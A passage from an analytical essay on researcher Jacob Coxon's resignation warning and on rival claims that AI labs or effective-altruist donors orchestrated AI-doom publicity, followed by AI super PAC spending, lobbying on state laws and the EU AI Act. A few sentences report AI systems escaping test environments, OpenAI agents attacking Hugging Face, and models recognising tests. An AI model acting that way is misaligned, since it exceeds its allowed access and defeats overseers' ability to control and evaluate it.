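paddo compared the two men's proposals and found that they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought that no private company should decide when to enter the last stage of the race. Amodei's plan left Anthropic to choose its own speed, with outside evaluators watching. The blogger concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That may be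 too harsh, since a chief executive who agrees in public that his researchers are right to be afraid gives his critics a quotation they can use for years. But it is true that he took Coxon's side without accepting the part of Coxon's argument that would have hurt Anthropic most.

### How long he worked there, and what he gave up

Coxon's first post said that he had spent three years doing pretraining research at both companies, which suggests a long stay at each. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for just four months. paddo also repeats a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and mentions critics who say he lasted six weeks. Coxon's own figure seems the best available, because he gave it in an interview under his own name and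 it did not flatter him.

Coxon said that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he owned none, whichever of these accounts is right. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before that point. If so, his first shares would have vested in early November, less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He couldn't have known the exact date of the share sale, but everyone in the industry knew one was coming.

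Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That is true, but he still holds shares in OpenAI, so he might profit if fear raises the value of every AI company. The temporary ban he suggested, though, would probably have lowered the value of those shares. The sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. It is somewhat better evidence than Hinton's departure from Google at 75, because Coxon had most of a career ahead of him and left the industry when its pay was enormous.

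Coxon did gain an audience. Wikipedia had an article about him the day after he resigned, and he told Wired that he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing body. Someone who wanted fame above all might also have resigned, but it would have been a big risk, because most people who resign from AI labs with a warning are soon forgotten.

His short stay matters more for judging what he could know. He had seen a lot of OpenAI and rather little of Anthropic, although the press mostly presented him as an Anthropic whistleblower. He also worked on making models more capable rather than safer. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is much stronger evidence about the state of Anthropic's safety research than anything Coxon said.

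### Why this warning spread

The size of the reaction makes both charges more persuasive. Leike and Mrinank Sharma had said much the same as Coxon to a fraction of the audience, Sharma only seven months earlier, so it's natural to suspect that somebody helped Coxon reach more people.

Other explanations are more ordinary. Coxon put it down to timing, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their test environments. Garrison Lovely agrees in his newsletter, Obsolete, crediting the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and calling the rival accounts "conspiracy theories". paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because a resignation alone is only one person's claim, but it starts to look like a disclosure once the head of alignment science endorses it and adds a number.

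Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood. Three separate opinion trackers found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was resigning. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects worth roughly $130 billion. By September, many people already resented the industry and were ready to believe the worst of it.

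He also describes an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, which makes others hear it more often. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread true claims as easily as false ones. So the 169 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma. They aren't evidence of a plot either, although a small, well-timed push might set off a cascade.

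### The charge against the companies

One group of critics was suspicious because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. On 16 September, Marx responded to Coxon's thread in the online magazine Zeteo, which had run an essay by Nate Soares the day before arguing that the threat was real. Marx doubted that humanity might have only ten years left, and suggested that parts of the industry wanted the public to think so. Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but were accidentally advertising their industry.

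Ioan Marc Jones made the charge most directly on 8 October in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He calls the episode "criti-hype", which he defines as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. When a new catastrophe arrives, he writes, he has no idea whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". When the companies call for regulation, he suspects that they want to raise their rivals' costs.

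Jones thinks rogue AI could help to build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and Pull the Plug was recruiting for a march against the industry. He complains that wild predictions make people less likely to believe the sober ones, and that journalists repeated Hubinger's 10% without asking where it came from. That seems fair, because the figure was a personal estimate rather than a measurement. But Jones also says that Coxon offered no evidence, which isn't quite right, since Coxon pointed to the recent break-outs and to models that recognise tests. Those are evidence that the labs' control over their models is imperfect, though they fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone within ten years.

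Coxon was an unlikely person to promote Anthropic, which weakens this charge. He had resigned, he owned no Anthropic shares, and he was asking politicians to consider stopping the work that investors were about to fund. His criticism was not "self-criticism" either, since he no longer worked there. Hubinger's reply was in one way worse for business, because Anthropic presents itself to corporate customers as the careful lab, and its own head of alignment science had just said publicly that the company had no plan for the most important safety problem.

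The episode did not help Anthropic before its share sale either. It helped to turn Amodei into a political target, which Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe as a worry for investors. The sale still broke records in November, and the fear may have either helped or hurt it.

It is plausible that Amodei benefited from the resignation without arranging it. Once the public was frightened, he could agree with the industry's most famous critic and offer his own milder plan as the responsible answer. This weaker charge is the shared-incentive version, applied to the company's response rather than to how the alarm began. But an executive who sincerely feared AI would also have done the same.

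### The charge against effective altruists

The opposite accusation was circulating within two days. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, which investigates the funding of nonprofits, said on X that Coxon's thread was the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". He thought its purpose was to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion".

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out Thayer's evidence. Well-known doomers' accounts shared Coxon's thread in the first minutes after it was posted, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show a post. Thayer said many of these people depend on the same few donors, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which spends Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets some of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Thayer also found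 it suspicious that the thread appeared so close in time to Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

Early sharing is weak evidence of coordination. People who work on AI risk follow one another and would share a resignation like Coxon's quickly whether or not anyone had asked them to. It would be useful to compare how fast the same accounts shared Leike's and Sharma's posts. The network alone also can't explain the reach of Coxon's thread, because it existed, with much the same donors, in 2024, when Leike's post got 6.1 million views, and in February 2026, when Sharma's got about 1 million. According to paddo, Sanders was already drafting his bill before Coxon resigned. Someone might have timed the thread to help the bill, but the closeness of the dates is weak evidence of that.

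Thayer's point about donors can also count against his accusation, because Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic, as he noted himself. If they had paid for a campaign to regulate AI into oblivion, they would have been spending money to destroy their own investment, which would be strange unless they thought the danger was real. They might instead have wanted moderate rules that Anthropic could operate under and its rivals couldn't, but then Thayer's accusation becomes the one Jones makes from the other side.

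Elon Musk's response shows how easily people confuse the two charges. Replying to Thayer, who blames safety advocates and Democrats, Musk wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid for a long time, and that Coxon's thread "was just the match that lit the fire". Ough quotes the remark as an example of the suspicion that AI companies want to excite investors and shut out competitors. The remark fits either charge because Musk didn't say whose operation it was. A few days later, he publicly agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down.

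Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and has spent decades trying to build it, believed the Coxon story at first, but followed up after his son looked into it. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work for the big labs and then chose his moment to go public, with help from a network practised at handling the media. Goertzel says Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either lab, but concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

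If Goertzel is right, outsiders can learn less from the resignation than many of them assumed, because Coxon was already afraid of AI when he arrived and wasn't converted by anything he saw inside. But holding a belief for a long time doesn't make it fake. An infiltrator who feared superintelligence would also be unlikely to choose to spend three years on pretraining, which makes models more powerful. More likely, Coxon had accepted the usual argument that people worried about AI should work at the companies building it, and then stopped believing it.

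David Sacks had put forward the general theory, his "Doomer Industrial Complex", ten months earlier. By the third week of September, a memo containing a version of it was circulating in the White House, written by an outside political adviser to President Trump. The adviser writes that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work.

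According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo for Axios, it presents effective altruism as a cultish fringe that puts "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It also brings up abortion, veganism and the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, but does not directly tie Amodei to the first two. Matthew Adelstein, the student who had answered Sacks, had already laughed at the cult comparison in an interview with Fortune (2025), saying he would like to see a cult dedicated to "saving 50,000 lives a year".

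The memo describes real connections but exaggerates them. Amodei didn't found effective altruism and says he isn't a member, and his sister told Wired that she doesn't identify with the term. Anthropic has an obvious reason to distance itself from the movement now that it is unpopular, so these denials are weak evidence. Still, the passages that Curi and Caputo quote from the memo show who knows whom, and none of them concerns Coxon or shows that anybody planned his resignation.

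The memo is also organised messaging, much like what it condemns. A political adviser wrote a set of talking points with Trump in mind and sent them round before an election, and sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates regard Amodei as an easy target. The people who repeat the talking points may still mean what they say about effective altruism. Some people who agree with them aren't on the right, including a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Axios that what the movement says about AI safety is "bullshit".

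### Who booked the interviews

On 24 September Pirate Wires, a technology publication, published the most specific evidence for the second charge. It announced on X that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many of the most prominent advocates of AI safety. One source with "direct knowledge" added that DEY. had booked Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the announcement to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

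Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation, telling Fox News "Not at all." Pirate Wires presented its story as contradicting that denial, and its announcement includes no response from Coxon or DEY. Pirate Wires relies on anonymous sources and plainly dislikes the cause, since it blames Coxon for stirring up a "panic". But the claim is specific enough that DEY could easily deny it if it were false.

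How badly the report damages Coxon depends on dates and on what he took the question to mean. Someone with 90 million views and many calls from journalists might well accept a publicist's help on the second day and still say truthfully that nobody had put him up to resigning. If DEY. was working for him before 8 September, "Not at all" was misleading at best. The claim about Soares suggests that it was, because the firm could hardly have planned around the resignation without knowing about it beforehand.

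Coxon certainly planned some of the publicity. Pearl reported that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and sceptics worked out that the paper published its story 18 minutes before his thread. paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time, and says that anyone who leaves with a message does the same. When Frances Haugen exposed Facebook in 2021, she also went to the Journal first and had professional help with the press. But she gave the Journal documents, and people could read those without having to trust her publicists. Coxon provided no documents, so more depends on whether people trust him, and a misleading answer about who was helping him would matter more than it would have in her case.

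If the Pirate Wires report is true, somebody organised the publicity, but that doesn't show Coxon was insincere. Charities, authors and bereaved parents who want a law changed also hire publicists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who resigned on their own initiative and arranged a newspaper exclusive would use such a firm, compared with 90% of people recruited by a campaign. Someone who had put the chance that a campaign recruited Coxon at 20% should then raise it to about 27%.

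It is even weaker evidence that Anthropic was behind him, because the firm also booked interviews for Soares, who wants Anthropic's work stopped. If Anthropic had wanted to stage a scare that made it look good before its share sale, it would have been reckless to use Soares's publicists.

### Two charges that don't fit together

People who distrust the warnings sometimes cite both charges, but doing so usually weakens their case, because evidence for one charge tends to count against the other.

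| | Charge against the companies | Charge against effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| **Who makes it** | Marx, Jones and, without alleging intent, Seymour | Thayer, Goertzel and the White House memo, after Sacks |
| **Supposed organiser** | The labs, or nobody | Safety groups and their donors |
| **Who gains** | The labs' shareholders | Safety groups and, for Thayer, Democrats |
| **What regulation is for** | To protect the big labs from rivals | To restrain or stop the labs |
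| **Best evidence** | The coming share sales, and Amodei's quick agreement | The report about DEY., and the shared donors |
| **Main difficulty** | Coxon attacked the labs and gave up his Anthropic shares | The same network had failed to spread earlier warnings |

The two charges could be reconciled. Safety advocates might have arranged the publicity, and Anthropic might then have used it, without any agreement between them. Showing a real alliance would require more, such as proof that the donors who own Anthropic shares were involved in the thread and were thinking of those shares at the time. The memo's reference to a "knot" implies something like this but includes no proof.

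Documents could support either charge. Strong evidence for the first would include messages about the thread between Coxon and Anthropic's managers from before 8 September, an arrangement that let him keep his shares after all, or advice from the bankers on the share sale that talk of extinction would help the price. Evidence for the second would include drafts of the thread with other people's edits, correspondence with Sanders's staff about the date, or a grant that paid Coxon to resign. Even these would show only that people had planned together. Showing that Coxon was insincere would require evidence that he had privately said he didn't believe what he wrote.

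The most useful document is probably DEY.'s contract, if there is one. If Coxon signed it on 9 September and paid DEY. himself, the Pirate Wires story would be a minor embarrassment. If a safety group signed it in August, that would mean the group had helped plan his exit and he had misled Fox News about it.

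## Who pays for the warnings and the promotion, and what laws they sought

US law makes much of the money in this dispute easier to trace than DEY.'s contract. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits mostly don't have to, though some large foundations publish their grants. If one campaign produced both the warnings and the promotion, we would expect the same people to pay for both and ask for the same laws.

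### Safety donors and their stakes in Anthropic

The largest funder of work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By the end of 2023 it had given the field more than $300 million, mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn funds many of the same groups. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute's biggest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens in 2021 worth about $665 million at the time.

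These donors don't all want the same thing from governments. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, whereas Coefficient Giving has paid for a lot of research that the labs welcome.

Some of the donors also own part of a lab. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested about $500 million. Bankman-Fried was then a major donor to effective altruist causes. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his own stake into a nonprofit, so he may not profit from it personally.

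Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in 2025. The family tie first involved OpenAI, though critics usually cite it as a link to Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Daniela's brother, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Open Philanthropy disclosed these roles when it announced the grant, along with the fact that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario and was engaged to Daniela.

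People plotting in secret would be unlikely to have published that. Anthropic has been less forthcoming about the connection. Curi and Caputo report that Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles on which the company trains Claude, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". That is hard to accept as a full description, given who paid for the company's early growth.

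Donors who own Anthropic shares have a financial reason to prefer moderate rules to a ban. Someone could check whether each donor's giving fits that incentive by comparing their grants to groups that want AI stopped with their grants to groups that want rules Anthropic could accept. The comparison wouldn't establish motive, because a donor who sincerely thought a ban was unrealistic might make the same grants.

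The Foundation for Freedom Online campaigns against what it regards as online censorship. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it alleges a loop in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise the alarming results, philanthropies pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear strengthens the case for giving the testers more power. It also says that investors in the labs support the institutions that assess those labs.

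That last point describes a real conflict of interest, and anyone who wants the law to put such testers inside the labs should have an answer to it. But the loop can arise without anyone planning it, and a similar one exists for car crashes, a danger nobody disputes. American car insurers pay for crash tests, publicise the worst results and save money when carmakers respond. The group also spends a lot of its article on matters that have little to do with the tests' accuracy, such as what the chief executive of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks about open borders.

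### Opposite sides in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI.

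Two former members of Congress set up Public First Action a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave the new group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), the group lobbies, runs issue advertisements and supports super PACs that back candidates from both parties.

In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group it funded from using the company's money to influence federal elections. Most newspapers had wrongly assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor the group had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors, so legal caution may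 have been one reason for the restriction. The silence was useful to both, because it made the group look richer and more threatening than it was.

The publication that exposed this belongs to a journalism centre that gets money from safety donors. Its reporting is some evidence that such donors don't buy friendly coverage, at least for Anthropic.

The restriction is weaker than it sounds. Public First Action is a nonprofit that may spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that elections must account for less than half of its spending. So for each $20 million it spends on public education, it can spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections. Education can also look much like campaigning. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call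 him about AI safeguards.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, the first $20 million from Anthropic and the rest from other donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the group's super PAC (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). He and five colleagues together gave more than $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg figures in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). These are small sums for people who own shares in Anthropic. The company also has a conventional political action committee, funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers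 and Candidates* (2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in June's Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

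In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the $250 million figure that appeared after the election also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The table lists the main races in which one or both AI networks took part.

| Race | Spending | Result |
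|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
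| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
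| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Neither side did well in close races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The faction that Anthropic supports succeeded in Colorado, but White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, doubts that the other AI super PACs would count the result as a shared victory.

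These results make it very hard to believe that the whole industry is running a single campaign. In New York the two networks spent about $23 million on messages that at least partly cancelled each other out. Leading the Future was trying to end a legislator's career for writing the kind of law that Public First wants, so the contest is unlikely to have been staged.

OpenAI was divided internally too. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to show that his own employees had pressed him to stop. The network then reported no new donations for July to September in its filings (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future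 stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The donors wanted different policies, but campaign-finance reformers tend to treat their money as one sum, which obscures the difference. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors and describes it as an effort to elect candidates who will advance "their preferred policies". The report is right that a tiny number of rich people paid for both sides of an argument that affects everyone.

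### What the companies asked legislators for

Election spending shows whom a company's backers like, but its position on a particular bill shows more about what it wants. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 by eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. Official lobbying reports name the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but not what they said about them, so the companies' letters and public statements are usually better evidence.

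California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if a model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, is milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was much closer to California's law, with a maximum fine of $3 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than both by requiring annual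 independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. It was the first state law to do so, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that month.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Opposed | Won changes that weakened it, then gave it qualified support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed, and campaigned for a veto |
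| **SB 53** | Asked for companies that met EU or federal standards to count as compliant | Endorsed | Left the opposition mainly to trade groups | Left the opposition mainly to trade groups | Criticised |
| **RAISE Act** | Welcomed the weaker final version | Raised concerns about an early version, welcomed the final one | Left the opposition mainly to trade groups | Opposed through an industry alliance that it co-founded | Opposed |
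| **SB 315** | Unclear | Says it supported new transparency laws in "several states", without naming them | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Federal override of state laws, 2025** | Asked for relief from state laws | Opposed the ten-year ban | Supported | Supported | Supported |

OpenAI's lobbying differs the most from its public statements. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a licence, arguing that such rules should come from Washington. Congress wasn't close to passing a national law, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no law, though a company may sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Daniel Kokotajlo said publicly that he was disappointed but not surprised by OpenAI's opposition.

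The RAISE Act shows a similar gap between OpenAI's public position and its president's political spending. OpenAI praised the final version in December 2025, and six months later a super PAC backed by its president, Brockman, had spent $8.1 million against one of the law's two main sponsors. Brockman gave the money personally, not for the company. However, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes super PACs with OpenAI ties as an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, and voters in Manhattan could understandably miss the distinction between his money and OpenAI's.

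The shared-incentive version predicts this pattern, since a company that warns about distant dangers while opposing immediate rules gets attention and avoids most of the burden of regulation. The pattern would also fit a company whose leaders had become less worried, or had always wanted rules only for models much stronger than the ones they were selling.

Anthropic, the lab that sounded most worried, helped to weaken the strongest state bill of its time, but was also friendlier to it than Google, Meta or OpenAI. It asked California to remove the state's power to sue a developer before any catastrophe had happened, and to drop a proposed new regulator. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, agreed to much of this. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill outright, although it would have covered his own AI company.

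Since then Anthropic has usually backed regulation that its competitors resisted. Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture at the expense of smaller rivals. That charge doesn't fit SB 53 or the final RAISE Act well, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic published a safety plan before any state required one, so a law that makes everyone publish one puts little extra burden on it and more on a large competitor that has been less careful. The timber company Bruce Yandle described was in the same position when it welcomed protection for the spotted owl. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a law that burdened it heavily.

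Anthropic's newer proposals would hurt the company more. In its July statement, Anthropic (2026) argues that transparency is no longer enough, and that governments should be able to fine developers and ultimately "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A regulator with that power could have blocked Mythos. But in the same statement Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and for action against "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Both measures would protect Anthropic from Chinese rivals, and they might also make the world safer if Anthropic is right about the danger.

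The statement also mixes alarm and promotion in a familiar way. To explain why regulation is urgent, it says that Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws and that better models will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have been the most consistent, mostly dismissing talk of extinction and mostly opposing laws based on it. Their spending fits that position. Meta reportedly set aside about $65 million in 2026 for state elections, which is not included in the $79 million total for federal seats. Few companies have worked harder to shape AI law, so these two would be strange exceptions if the whole industry used doom warnings to get the laws it wants.

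### Did talk of extinction soften Europe's AI Act?

Kayser-Bril argues that the extinction warnings weakened the Act by drawing politicians' attention away from the present harms it was meant to address. If so, we would expect that lobbyists used the extinction argument, that the Act became weaker after the warnings began in the spring of 2023, and that the politicians who weakened it were the ones who worried about extinction.

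The lobbying evidence mostly counts against a coordinated campaign. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in risky ways. TIME obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on businesses that put a general-purpose model to a risky use, not on the company that built it. These companies tried to soften the EU's AI Act by making their products sound ordinary. They were doing so months before the pause letter, so the strategy can't have begun with the letter.

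Altman's behaviour in May 2023 fits Kayser-Bril's story a little better. The month he signed the extinction statement, he said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then took it back within days. He was frightened of future AI and unhappy about present rules at the same time. But he threatened to leave because the rules might be unworkable, and didn't say Europe should worry about extinction instead.

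The drafts of the law are even harder to reconcile with the claim. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 barely covered general-purpose models such as GPT-3. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament adopted a version with new duties for the companies that build them and wider bans on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. Members had settled most of that text by May. So in the months when warnings of catastrophe were loudest, the Parliament made its version stricter on both present and future harms, probably mainly because of ChatGPT.

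The most serious attempt to weaken the rules for these models came that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. They were worried about competitiveness, especially for two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's leaders are dismissive of talk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute and Yoshua Bengio, who take that risk very seriously, were among those who fought the proposal. From Kayser-Bril's account, we would expect the two sides to be reversed.

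Under the final deal, reached in December 2023, developers of the largest models must test them for "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations belongs in this group. Its introductory text lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider. Fear of losing control of AI seems to have added duties for the frontier labs.

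Companies did win some concessions on present harms. The Act treats AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan as high-risk, but a late change lets a supplier decide for itself that a system doing only a minor task is not high-risk. Civil rights groups protested, with good reason. National governments had already asked for a similar exemption in December 2022, before the famous warnings, so the warnings are unlikely to have caused the change.

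Kayser-Bril also says that Ursula von der Leyen was pushing to weaken the Act within months of repeating the extinction warnings in September 2023. The Commission's clearest proposal to weaken it came only in November 2025. It would have delayed the rules on high-risk systems because, the Commission said, technical standards weren't ready and European business needed simpler laws.

The warnings may still have diverted politicians, who might otherwise have spent some of their limited time in 2023 on biased hiring software instead of runaway machines. Many conversations between lobbyists and officials also leave no public record. But to show that talk of extinction was the industry's most successful strategy, one would need to find at least one rule that companies escaped because of it, and there isn't one in the history of the Act.

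### How far the ties go

The funders fall into two loose groups. In one, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president fund candidates who favour light rules. In the other, AI safety donors hold shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for public education about AI's risks, alongside a super PAC that its chief executive supports. The two groups compete for customers as well as votes, so each has a commercial reason to want the other's preferred laws to fail.

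The case for coordination is strongest within the second group. Anthropic, some of its early investors and several of the nonprofits that praise or test it have known one another for years, and they share an organised effort to make politicians take AI risk seriously. Anthropic says openly that its donation is one way of trying to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". This supports a limited form of the safety-campaign version, though critics who use it against the nonprofits often leave out that an AI company is one of the funders.

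People who believed AI might kill everyone, and had $40 million to spend, would also be expected to spend some of it on organised lobbying to change the law. They might also be too quick to believe that the best law for humanity was one their own company could easily comply with. We can't tell from Anthropic's record so far whether it backs laws out of conviction or because they suit it, since the laws it has backed have placed little burden on it. Its response to a bill that let a regulator block its next model, just as an overseas competitor was about to release one, would be more revealing.

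## What warnings do to investors, customers, voters and regulators

It is easier to test whether fear sells AI than why a lab backs a law, because sales depend on how people respond to the warnings. Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and says it has "worked brilliantly". Whether she is right doesn't depend on what executives intended, since a sincere warning can bring in money by accident and deliberate marketing often fails.

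### Extinction stories and present harms

The largest experiments so far tested whether warnings distract people rather than whether they increase sales. Bender, Hanna and other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

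Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

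The extinction headlines alarmed people slightly, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms didn't fall consistently, and people still thought those harms more likely than a catastrophe.

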